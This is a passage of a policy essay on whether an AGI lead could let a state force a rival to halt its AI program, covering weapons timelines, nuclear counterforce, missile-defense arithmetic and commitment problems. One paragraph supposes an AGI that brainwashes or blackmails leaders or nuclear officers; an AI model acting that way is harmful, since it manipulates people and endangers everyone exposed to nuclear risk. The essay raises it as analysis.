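A lead of a few months could still be decisive if military progress becomes very fast. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to speed it up about tenfold. At that rate, a four-month lead would be worth a little over three years of ordinary military progress, and a seven-month lead almost six. Either would be a real advantage, but far short of the 20 to 30 year lead he attributes to the coalition in the Gulf War.

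### Months of lead and years of production

Weapons usually take much longer to develop than AI models. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that major American weapons programs take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. A tenfold speed-up would cut this to about 14 months, twice the average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models. To finish within seven months, the leader would have to work about 20 times as fast, and it would then have no time left to demonstrate the weapon or wait for the rival to respond.

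That average is for weapons such as aircraft, ships and missiles, and simpler ones can take much less time. During the Gulf War, the US Air Force needed a bomb that could reach deep bunkers. It made the bombs partly from old howitzer barrels and dropped the first in combat within weeks. A leader with AGI might do something similar by putting new software into drones it already had. But the Air Force needed only a handful of bombs, whereas a leader trying to intimidate China would need many weapons.

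New factories would take longer still. In the figures Sytsma collected, a chip factory takes between two and a half and six and a half years to build, and a data center between 15 months and five and a half years. Even the shortest of these times is longer than the longest gap Epoch measured between American and Chinese models. AGI could draw up the plans quickly, but construction would still take time.

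Weisiger gives two more reasons to expect less from being first. Today's AI is impressive at many things but fails unexpectedly at simple ones. He expects the first military AGI to have similar blind spots, which an enemy would look for. Those blind spots are another reason to use part of the lead for testing. He also thinks armies could get many of the benefits of fast decisions from AI well short of AGI. A rival only slightly behind would therefore have most of those benefits too.

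Some of the gains may also favor defenders. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack, writing that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense." This would weaken a leading state's threat to invade, but it matters less if that state only wants to destroy data centers from a distance.

His case is strongest if AI improves gradually. He grants that nobody can predict what a weapon invented by AGI would look like, and a truly new one might not face any of the defenses he describes. But a government planning to force a halt needs some reason to think such a weapon will exist and can be ready in time.

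### Codebreaking in December 2026

Some military capabilities don't require manufacturing. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

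Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Like the companies, it saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

This is good evidence that AI can produce a security-relevant capability suddenly, without years of procurement. A state that had found the weaknesses alone might have used them to read other governments' messages. But two companies found them separately, so if one advanced model can reach an idea, others may soon be able to as well. Both companies are American and used unreleased models, so a Chinese company might have needed several more months.

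On December 2, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to the newer standards faster, and both companies now plan to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027. The standards are public, so China can adopt them too, or use its own. Replacing old cryptography across a whole country takes much longer than at one company, so an attacker would have some time before the switch was complete.

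If a leader used such a weakness in a threat, the rival would learn that its codes were weak and could begin replacing them the same day, starting with the ones that protect its weapons and its AI laboratories. By contrast, a defense against a missile the rival had seen tested might take years to build. The leader would probably get more from keeping the weakness secret and using it to find out how far the rival's AGI program had got.

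## Whether AGI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent

A state that can still destroy the AGI leader's cities can refuse a demand to halt its AI program, however badly it would do in a conventional war. North Korea is an extreme example. It has 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, as political scientist James Fearon points out in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race.

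Among possible rivals in AI, China and Russia are best able to refuse in this way. Sam Winter-Levy, who has worked on AI and nuclear strategy with Nikita Lalwani, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even a technologically dominant state can impose on its adversaries. If AI undermined deterrence, the dominant state could coerce its adversaries in ways no state can today. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to undermine deterrence.

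### The forces a leader would have to destroy

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that Russia had about 4,400 usable warheads in January 2026 and China about 620. Their estimates for China break down as follows:

| Type of force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | 343 | 221 |
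| Missiles on mobile launchers | 432 | 288 |
| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Other warheads in storage | – | 19 |

About 480 of these warheads belong to missiles with a range of at least 10,000 kilometers, enough to reach some or all of the continental United States.

China keeps most of its warheads in storage, apart from their launchers. Kristensen and Korda think perhaps 34 were on missiles in January 2026. A surprise attack on the storage sites could destroy many warheads at once. China seems to be correcting this weakness. The US Defense Department says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos and begun building the ability to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the attacker's warheads land.

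China's arsenal is also growing. It had about 290 warheads in 2019, and the Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that the main motive is fear that American strikes and missile defenses could together leave China unable to retaliate. If Zhang is right, a leading state that used AGI to improve its strikes or its defenses would probably face a larger arsenal as a result.

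### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Silos don't move, so accurate missiles can destroy them if they arrive before the rival launches. Submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly because an attacker doesn't know where they are. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate both, including today's quietest submarines. He also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip across the border, find the rival's nuclear weapons and sabotage them.

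*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a case that depends less on new inventions. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford systems that have so far cost too much. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and satellites with lasers might detect submarines near the surface in clear weather. Because both provide only glimpses, underwater drones would have to follow each submarine after a satellite found it. The radar satellites could also look for mobile launchers.

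In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of ordinary progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, which should serve for decades. Before the last one first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires. The paper offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, and assumes that a century's worth of discoveries about undersea sensing is there to be made.

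Physics may limit those discoveries. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that churning seawater degrades the sound of a submarine's engine, and faster research will not change that. This is a good reason to doubt that listening devices will make submarines easy to find, but it does not apply to radar or lasers. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale writes that the United States could already detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s.

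A rival that feared such tracking could respond in many ways. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* lists decoys, camouflage, tunnels, movement at night and attacks on the satellites themselves, and many of these are low-tech. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, out of reach of enemy navies. The attacker would also have to destroy everything it found at almost the same moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, adds that an attacker with only a rough idea of a submarine's position would have to use up warheads on large areas of ocean.

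The search would be much harder if the rival expected an attack. Pimpale finds that a disarming strike is most feasible when it comes without warning in peacetime. Mobile launchers are then in their garrisons, bombers are at their airfields, and only a handful of submarines are at sea. The leading state would lose much of this advantage if it first demanded that the rival halt its AI program, because an ultimatum would give the rival time to send its launchers onto the roads and its submarines to sea.

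If the leader built forces openly to make its rival give in, the rival would also see what it had to defend against. Pimpale thinks the leader's better AI would still let it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise the next. He estimates that once a state's AI lead was large enough, it would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rivals, far longer than the current American lead of months.

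### Missile defense at industrial scale

A first strike doesn't have to destroy every missile if the leading state can intercept the ones that survive. Aschenbrenner thinks robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival has. By Pimpale's figures, the United States today has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target.

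The usual objection to missile defense is that it costs more to stop a missile than to build one. Pimpale illustrates this with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. He then supposes that AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, which would make defense the better investment.

That example requires a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile. If each interceptor still had an independent 55 percent chance of hitting, the leader would need six to have a 99 percent chance of stopping one warhead. It would then pay $6 million to stop a $1 million missile. Better accuracy would reduce the leader's cost, but not below $1 million.

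Even a tenfold fall in costs may be optimistic. Pimpale examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, sales and administration 21 or 22 percent, and making and delivering the products the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI eliminated the first two costs, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

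Pimpale gives some reasons to expect production to become cheaper too. Part of production is office work, and some components cost far more than their materials. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, which companies must recover from a small number of sales. But a factory that made thousands of interceptors would already spread those costs over many units, so AI would save less on each one.

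A leader with a much larger economy might not care about the ratio. At $1 million each, six interceptors for each of 600 warheads would cost $3.6 billion, which the United States could easily afford. Interceptors in orbit would cost more in total, because at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. In the longer version, Pimpale imagines about 100,000 of them, which would cost $100 billion at the same price. A superpower could still afford that, so cost alone may not save the rival's deterrent.

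The rival could also make interception harder. Decoys are cheaper than interceptors, and if the defense can't tell them from warheads, it has to shoot at them too. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably, and weapons that enter orbit before coming down on their target. Since the defender would have to track all of these at once, he thinks the problem would quickly become impossible to compute.

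Fearon argues that a state facing a near-perfect missile shield could also deliver nuclear weapons by underwater drone or smuggle them into the leader's territory in advance. He sees little reason to expect governments to stop this when they can't stop drug smuggling. Smuggling bombs would be a desperate measure, because the rival would have to leave nuclear weapons on enemy soil, and their discovery could start a war. Underwater weapons are a more realistic option, and Russia is already developing them. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia claimed a successful test of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, in October 2025 and launched a submarine to carry it the next month. Russia has also tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed distance of 14,000 kilometers. Fearon thinks Russia began developing such weapons partly out of concern about American missile defenses.

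### Interference with command systems

The leading state could try to block the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think cyberattacks may be the most plausible way to do this. A command bunker 700 meters underground is safe from a strike, but the networks connecting it to the missiles are more exposed. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking could shut down the armed forces of any state without superintelligence.

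Goldstein and Salib reply that American nuclear weapons are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly, but someone might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. Fearon proposes that threatened states isolate those systems from outside networks more strictly than they do today, although Stuxnet showed that isolation is not a complete defense. For messages that must go by radio, he suggests adding printed tables of random codes to ordinary encryption. If the sender and receiver keep the tables secret and use each code only once, no mathematical discovery can break these codes. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in December 2026 would therefore not help an attacker break them.

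Even a successful cyberattack might disable a rival's nuclear deterrent only temporarily. Fearon notes that a state whose communications failed would eventually restore them, so the state leading in AGI would have to destroy its rival's weapons or overthrow its government before then.

Cutting communications could also set off the retaliation it was meant to prevent. British prime ministers write a "letter of last resort" to submarine commanders, with orders to follow if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead. In both cases, loss of contact with the capital is one sign that it may be time to retaliate.

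Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the officers who control its nuclear weapons. He doubts nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems if such an AGI existed. He also warns against arguments that assume AGI can do anything physics allows, because people can then answer every countermeasure by imagining a new power, and no policy could ever be good enough.

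### An operation that nobody can rehearse

Fearon's most important objection applies to all these methods. To disarm a well-prepared rival, the leader would have to complete thousands of uncertain steps in a single operation it had never carried out. The sensors, software, missiles and people would all have to work as intended. A national air traffic system is also very complicated, but it runs every day, so its operators can learn from their mistakes. A leader trying to disarm China could not learn this way, because it could not rehearse the operation against China's actual forces.

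An AGI could simulate the attack, perhaps much better than today's planners can. But any simulation depends on assumptions about the rival's forces. Fearon argues that the leader could not tell whether the AGI's forecast was more accurate or badly misleading, because there would be no real attacks to compare it with.

The leader could test some parts of the plan in advance. It could follow Chinese submarines for a year and compare its records with what satellites saw in port, and it could practice on its own submarines. If the tracking system lost a submarine, the leader would learn of the failure without starting a war. Fearon's objection is therefore weaker for tracking than for the attack itself. But even a perfect record of tracking known submarines would not reveal whether China had hidden other weapons.

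Fearon also points out that a commander can choose by flipping a coin in private. An AGI lacks the information to predict the result, so it could not work out in advance which road a mobile launcher would take. However, choosing the road at random does not protect the launcher from a sensor that tracks it the whole way.

The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that no computer, not even an AGI, could solve the sensor fusion problems that a disarming strike would involve. Sensor fusion, which Fearon describes as the focus of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, means combining readings from many sensors into one picture of what is where. This includes deciding which readings come from the same object. If two satellites each detect ten vehicles, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the first ten with the second. With a third satellite, there are about 13 trillion. Decoys add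 more objects, and missing or false readings make the matching harder still. Geist bases his conclusion on results in theoretical computer science. Fearon calls it a stronger claim than his own.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the attacker needs an exact answer in every case. Results of this kind usually show that no fast method can guarantee one, but they don't rule out good approximations, or exact answers in easier cases. A computer doesn't have to check all 13 trillion possibilities if most are obviously wrong. For example, a truck in one province can't be the truck seen a second later in another. Better sensors also make the matching easier, and almost none would be needed if an underwater drone followed each of China's six missile submarines from port.

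Approximate answers are good enough for most military purposes, but a disarming strike must be almost free of mistakes. Geist's argument is therefore most convincing for a large force of mobile launchers among many decoys. It doesn't apply to silos, whose positions are known, or to warheads in storage, and it has little bearing on cyberattacks. An attacker's lack of information may protect launchers more reliably than the difficulty of the computation, since no computer can locate a launcher in a tunnel from sensors that can't see into it.

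### The arithmetic of 600 warheads

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads. Suppose the leading state has a probability *q* of stopping each one, either by destroying it before launch or by intercepting it. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 600 is *q*⁶⁰⁰.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through | Chance that at most two get through |
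|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% | 98% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% | more than 99.9% |

The "99%" interception rate that Aschenbrenner cites from Iran's 2024 attack on Israel would let through an average of six of the 600 warheads.

A leader could reach the higher figures by combining methods. If its first strike destroyed 95 percent of the warheads and its defenses stopped 98 percent of the rest, one in a thousand would get through (the second row of the table). The leader would then have a 45 percent chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion. A government prepared to lose two cities would have much better odds of keeping its losses within that limit, but it is hard to imagine an elected government accepting such a loss to stop another country's AI program.

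Larger arsenals are harder to stop completely. If a defense had a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each warhead, its chance of stopping all of them would be 37 percent against the 1,000 warheads that China may have by 2030, and about 1 percent against Russia's 4,400.

In reality the outcomes would be correlated, because warheads share submarines, storage sites and communications, and the leader's weapons share sensors and software. Suppose the 600 warheads come in 50 groups of 12 (each of China's six submarines, for example, carries 12 missiles), and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each group as a whole. The chance that no warhead gets through is then 61 percent, compared with 0.2 percent if the outcomes were independent. But the average number that get through is still six, because 12 warheads survive whenever the leader misses a group.

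A shared weakness in the leader's plan would be worse. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that China has secretly learned to deceive the satellites the attack depends on. If it has, many warheads will survive, and dozens or hundreds might get through. The overall chance of complete success therefore can't be higher than 95 percent, however well everything else works. If the leader has a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each warhead when the satellites are not deceived, the overall chance of complete success is about 89 percent.

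The leader also has no good way to confirm its figures before attacking. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, an engineer would need about 30,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure. The leader might manage that for software, but not for sinking submarines. The 5 percent chance of deception depends on a secret that China would try to keep, so trials would help even less there, and the real figure might be 1 percent or 30 percent.

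### If deterrence holds, and if it weakens

Goldstein and Salib conclude that the winner of the AGI race will rule the world only if AGI undermines nuclear deterrence. If deterrence holds, they expect that an America that lost the race could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. A rival of the United States that lost would presumably be in the same position.

A rival's nuclear weapons would give it only limited protection. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A state with AGI could therefore win many proxy wars against nuclear-armed rivals without disarming them.

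An attack on a rival's AI program would fall between a proxy war and an invasion in severity. A government might not risk its own destruction over data centers, since losing them is much less serious than losing territory. But if it agreed with Aschenbrenner that a state without superintelligence would be helpless, it might see losing its AI program as losing its independence.

If AGI threatens nuclear deterrence, Goldstein and Salib expect states to take dangerous steps to preserve it. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. If drones guided by AGI could kill the president, the government might give that authority to more people. Other states might copy Dead Hand and rig their missiles to launch automatically unless someone sent a coded message at regular intervals to stop them. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile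 on its own territory, hoping that fear of a nuclear winter would protect it, and missile defense would be useless against that threat. All these measures would make an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war more likely.

The danger could come well before any state could disarm another. In another chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Fearon may be right that a disarming strike will never be reliable, but a frightened government in Beijing or Moscow might not agree. China began building its launch-on-warning capability before anyone had AGI-designed weapons. Other countries with launch-on-warning systems have already had several false alarms, and a state that feared AI-enabled attacks on its sensors would have less time to check the next alarm and less reason to trust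 those sensors.

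## Whether a rival would believe the threat and the promise

A leader that can't be sure of disarming its rival has to persuade the rival's government of two things. The first is that the leader will carry out its threat if the program continues, which is *p* in the model from the first section. The second is that the rival's position after a halt will be tolerable, which determines *A*. A weapon that makes the threat more credible can also make the government doubt that its position would be tolerable.

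### An auction in risk

In RAND's collection, Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match. Size, strength and skill decided it, so the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the issue. Between nuclear powers, he argues, conflict is more like an auction, in which how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war, or use a few nuclear weapons, and its opponent must then match that step or back down.

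North Korea has done well in this kind of contest. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him. The United States has thousands more warheads, but Fearon sees no sign that this advantage helped make Kim stop developing nuclear weapons.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gains *v* if its opponent backs down, gains nothing if it backs down itself, and loses 1,000 in a nuclear war. It will accept a risk of war of up to *v* / (*v* + 1,000). A rival that values its AI program at 50 will accept a risk of almost 5 percent. A leading state that values stopping that program at 20 will accept only about 2 percent, so it will back down first, even if it is much stronger.

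Superiority can still help the leader in an auction. If better defenses cut its losses in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 200, it will accept a 9 percent risk of war and can outbid the rival. The defenses can be imperfect, but the leader must trust them, and the rival must know that the leader trusts them.

A rival told to give up AGI probably has more at stake than the state making the demand. In the payoffs Drexler uses in AI Prospects, a state that moves from mutual security to domination gains only 5, while the state it dominates loses 195. Drexler says these figures reflect material welfare and may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred territory.

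The leader might care just as much if it thought the rival's AGI threatened its own survival. It might fear being overtaken, but this fear should be weakest when the leader is furthest ahead, which is also when its threats are strongest. It might instead fear that the rival would lose control of its AGI. That risk doesn't shrink as the lead grows, but the leader's own AGI poses the same risk, and the rival would quickly point this out.

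Mueller, in the same collection, is certain that some attacks on AI programs would be too subtle or limited to provoke a nuclear response, although nobody knows in advance how far an attack could go before provoking one. A threat of sabotage is therefore easier to believe than a threat of missile strikes, but it is also less frightening, and sabotage may only delay the program.

Mueller discusses several ways to make a threat of retaliation more believable, which would also apply to a demand that a rival halt its AI program. A government can commit itself so publicly that backing out would be embarrassing, or it can announce exactly what will trigger a response, although the rival can then safely do anything short of that. Over the past decade, American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to act on such threats. The extreme solution is to let a machine retaliate automatically, like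 the doomsday machine that the strategist Herman Kahn imagined.

Some threats are believable on their own because carrying them out would serve the threatener's interests anyway. If the leading state wants an excuse to attack, its threat is believable, but its rival has little reason to think that complying would keep it safe.

### Proving that a secret weapon works

The rival must also believe that the leader's weapons work. The United States could show the world an atomic bomb in 1945 because knowing about the bomb did not help anyone stop it. But a rival that learns of a new way to track submarines or break into a command network can start looking for a defense. If the leader keeps the method secret, though, its claim sounds just like a bluff.

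Suppose, in the model from the first section, that *V* is 100, *d* is 0.9, *p* is 0.8 and *L* is 50. The leader has a secret weapon that would almost certainly end the rival's program, but the rival puts the chance (*s*) at only 0.3, so it halts only if *A* exceeds 42. A convincing demonstration raises *s* to 0.9 and lowers the threshold to about −1, so the rival would halt even if it expected to gain nothing from the settlement. If the rival later finds a partial defense that lowers *s* to 0.5, the threshold rises to 28. The leader should therefore set a short deadline after a demonstration, and the rival should stall while it looks for a defense.

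Sometimes a leader can prove a result without revealing the method. For example, it could give the rival copies of the rival's own secret documents. The rival would know that someone had obtained them, but not how, and might waste months hunting for a human spy. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses but withheld their methods. Britain's confirmation still gave foreign governments good reason to believe them.

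Industrial capacity is safer to reveal, because seeing a factory turn out thousands of drones a day doesn't by itself let a rival reduce that output. Fearon suspects that AGI's most important military effects may come from making a country's defense industry radically more efficient.

The leading state may not be certain of its own weapons either. Fearon points out that once cyberattacks are common, a government can't tell whether an enemy is inside its systems, so it becomes less confident that any complicated operation will work. He thinks this could make peace slightly more likely if both sides have the problem. A state whose AGI could remove intruders from its own systems and disable its rival's would be much more confident.

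### Why a sincere promise may not last

Even a rival that believes the threat might refuse to halt because it doesn't believe the promise that comes with it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, which arises when a state would like to make a promise that it will later have no reason to keep. James Fearon explained the problem in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006.

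Suppose the leader and the rival are dividing influence worth 100. If the rival fought now, it would expect to get 40 and lose 10 to the damage of war, so it should accept any settlement worth more than 30. The leader offers 45, and the rival halts its AI program. Five years later, the leader's AI has improved and the rival's has not. The rival would now get only 10 from a war, and the damage would cancel that out. The leader can therefore cut the rival's share to 5, and the rival will still prefer this to fighting.

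The rival's government can work this out before it halts its AI program. If it expects 45 a year for five years and 5 a year for the next fifteen, the settlement is worth an average of 15 a year, half what it would get by fighting. It therefore refuses an offer that would have left both sides better off if the leader could have been held to it.

The leading state may honestly intend to keep its promise, but its later governments will decide whether to do so, and by then the rival will be too weak to object. The rival therefore has reason to doubt the promise even though neither side has lied or misjudged the other's strength. Patell and Guest cite Powell's work as the standard example of how a shift in power can turn bargaining into war even when both sides have complete information.

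The problem is worse when the concession is itself a source of power. Fearon's example was Finland in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands near Leningrad, among other concessions. The Finns refused because they feared that Stalin would use these gains to demand more, and in the war that followed they lost more territory than he had asked for. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, a state that gave up its AI program would give up far more future power than a few islands could provide.

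The model can show what greater superiority does to the promise. Let *k* be the chance that the leader keeps its promise, *G* the value of the rival's position if it does, and *B* the value if it doesn't. Then

*A* = *k* × *G* + (1 − *k*) × *B*

Suppose *G* is 60 and *B* is −40. If the rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the leader will keep its promise, *A* is 40. If the leader's new weapons lower that chance to 60 percent, *A* falls to 20. In the last example of the first section, the same fall kept the rival building, even though the new weapons made the threat much more frightening.

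*k* might fall for two reasons as the leader grows stronger. Patell and Guest call them the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The first is that punishments that would restrain the United States today might mean little to a country that dominated the world. The second is that the leader's intentions might change, because new people take office and because great power can change the people who hold it. Nobody in government has ever had that much power, so a rival can't learn much from how officials have behaved with less.

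### Binding the leader in advance

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. In their basic model, a promise not to trample is believable only if the country making it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain by trampling. Making the promise in public creates some penalty for breaking it, because the president would look dishonest. But American voters might not mind if a president deceived an adversary for their country's benefit, and foreign governments could do little to punish a country that was already dominant.

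Spending money on gestures of goodwill doesn't solve the problem either. A leader that planned to trample its rivals would spend just as much to keep them quiet until it was ready, and might spend more because it would have more to gain.

Patell and Guest therefore consider a range of other measures, the last three of which they regard as speculative:

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
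|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Gives repeated evidence of current intentions | Talk is cheap, and intentions can change |
| AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty | They would refuse to help with trampling | Developers can't yet make refusals reliable or prove them to outsiders |
| More oversight of secret weapons programs | Congress could object to dangerous uses | Could alert rivals that new weapons are coming |
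| A larger role for Congress in decisions to attack | A president could not act alone | Covert or very short attacks might escape the rules |
| Assets held by a third party (escrow) | The leader loses them if it breaks its promise | It might take them back by force or no longer need them |
| Weapons that work only in defense | The leader could not use them to strike first | It might deceive them or build other weapons |
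| Automatic shutdown of the leader's own AI or weapons after a first strike | Attacking would hurt the attacker | False alarms, and new systems without the shutdown |

Rules on going to war could easily fail to cover new technology. A bill introduced in Congress in 2014 would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons could fall outside that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and end within an hour.

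Escrow looks more promising because the leader could keep using what it had pledged. The United States could put many AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But if American computing capacity doubled every seven months, as the world's does, chips that made up 20 percent of it today would make up only 5 percent after 14 months unless the United States kept adding more. Patell and Guest suggest that the pledge could grow with the American economy.

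The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent for automatic punishment. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. In that case, much stronger countries were threatening a middle-sized one. A dominant state, by contrast, would have to build the punishment into its own data centers or weapons, and Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today.

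They conclude that adversaries would be very hard to reassure if they were sure that the United States would become dominant and would want to trample them. Reassurance would be easier if adversaries doubted that dominance was possible, that the United States was about to achieve it, or that Washington would use it against them. Several modest measures together might then keep them from starting a preventive war.

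A leader that demands a halt removes two of these three helpful doubts. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that dominance is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will achieve it if so, and a 40 percent chance that it would then trample the rival. The rival's estimate of the overall danger is 10 percent. If the United States makes its threat believable by demonstrating weapons that convince the rival of the first two points, that estimate rises to 40 percent, even though the rival's opinion of American intentions hasn't changed.

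Patell and Guest also note that a promise might need to last only until the rival catches up or the balance otherwise changes. But a rival that halts its AI program gives up its best chance of catching up, so the leader's promise would have to last as long as the halt. Reassuring that rival would therefore be harder than in the situation their paper considers.

### Benefits and protection from the worst

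Sharing the benefits of AI, which is Amodei's carrot, raises *G*, the value of a kept promise, but this adds little to *A* if the rival doesn't expect the leader to keep its promise. If *k* is 0.2, raising *G* by 40 adds only 8 to *A*, while raising *B*, the value of a broken promise, from −40 to 0 adds 32. A distrustful rival should therefore care more about limiting its losses from a broken promise than about being promised more benefits.

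A rival's nuclear arsenal is its most obvious protection if it halts its AI program. A leader that gave up trying to neutralize the arsenal would make halting safer for the rival, but would also remain exposed to the rival's nuclear threats. Mueller similarly argues in RAND's collection that being vulnerable to punishment can reassure a rival, but only if the rival believes it could inflict enough pain to prevent misbehavior.

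Benefits the leader delivers before the halt are also worth more to a distrustful rival, because they don't depend on *k*. The leader can cut off access to an AI system, but it can't take back the formula for a medicine once it has shared it. A government that remembered Libya would probably insist on benefits that can't be taken back. But the most valuable benefits may be technologies that would also make the rival stronger, and a leader seeking superiority would be reluctant to hand those over early.

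Mueller considers joint AI development, exchanges of technology between American and Chinese companies, and even deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack. He suggests that a multinational project without China might still reassure Beijing if China expected America's allies to have a moderating influence. For now, he expects rewards and reassurance to work better with other countries than with China. Reputations change slowly, and people abroad tend to notice what confirms their suspicions. Racing hard to win makes it more difficult to look harmless, but slowing down might not improve China's opinion of the United States much.

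### Warnings about a shared danger

Drexler tries to avoid the problem of believable threats by proposing "coercive cooperation", in which a state pressures a rival only towards outcomes that would also be good for the rival. He thinks governments end up in arms races because they consider mutual security impossible and refuse to be subordinate, so competition is the only option they take seriously. Even if they learned that mutual security was possible, distrust and institutions built around winning would make it hard to pursue.

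The pressure would come mainly from warnings, which Schelling distinguished from threats. A state making a threat says it will do something it might later prefer not to do, such as starting a nuclear war over an attack on an ally. A warning describes what would happen anyway, such as the state defending its own territory if invaded. In AI Prospects, Drexler argues that a state could warn its rival that an uncontrolled AI race might destroy them both. The credibility of this warning would not depend on the state's willingness to carry it out.

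The rival would still have to believe the danger was real, and a leading state that issued this warning while racing ahead would not be very convincing. If the danger comes from AI that nobody can control, stopping only the rival's program would leave much of that danger in place. Drexler also expects the leading state to build up its forces if the rival understands that mutual security is possible but rejects it. He regards this as a natural response, not a punishment, but the rival might still see it as a punishment.

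Drexler believes that AI can make defense dominant. He bases this on what he calls a truism, that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything." Fearon's warning against assuming that AGI can do whatever physics allows applies to this claim too. If AI favors attack, or if inspectors can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, mutual security may not be possible.

A large advantage of coercive cooperation over an ultimatum is that it doesn't require the rival to halt its AI program. Drexler wants to redirect the competition towards defensive weapons and ways of verifying them, using the skills and factories the arms race has already produced. A rival that kept its AI program would be less exposed to a broken promise. But the leader would have to give up hope of being the only state with AGI.

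### What Washington and Beijing say

The American and Chinese governments have recently begun to talk about a shared danger, though in vague terms. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on September 24, 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

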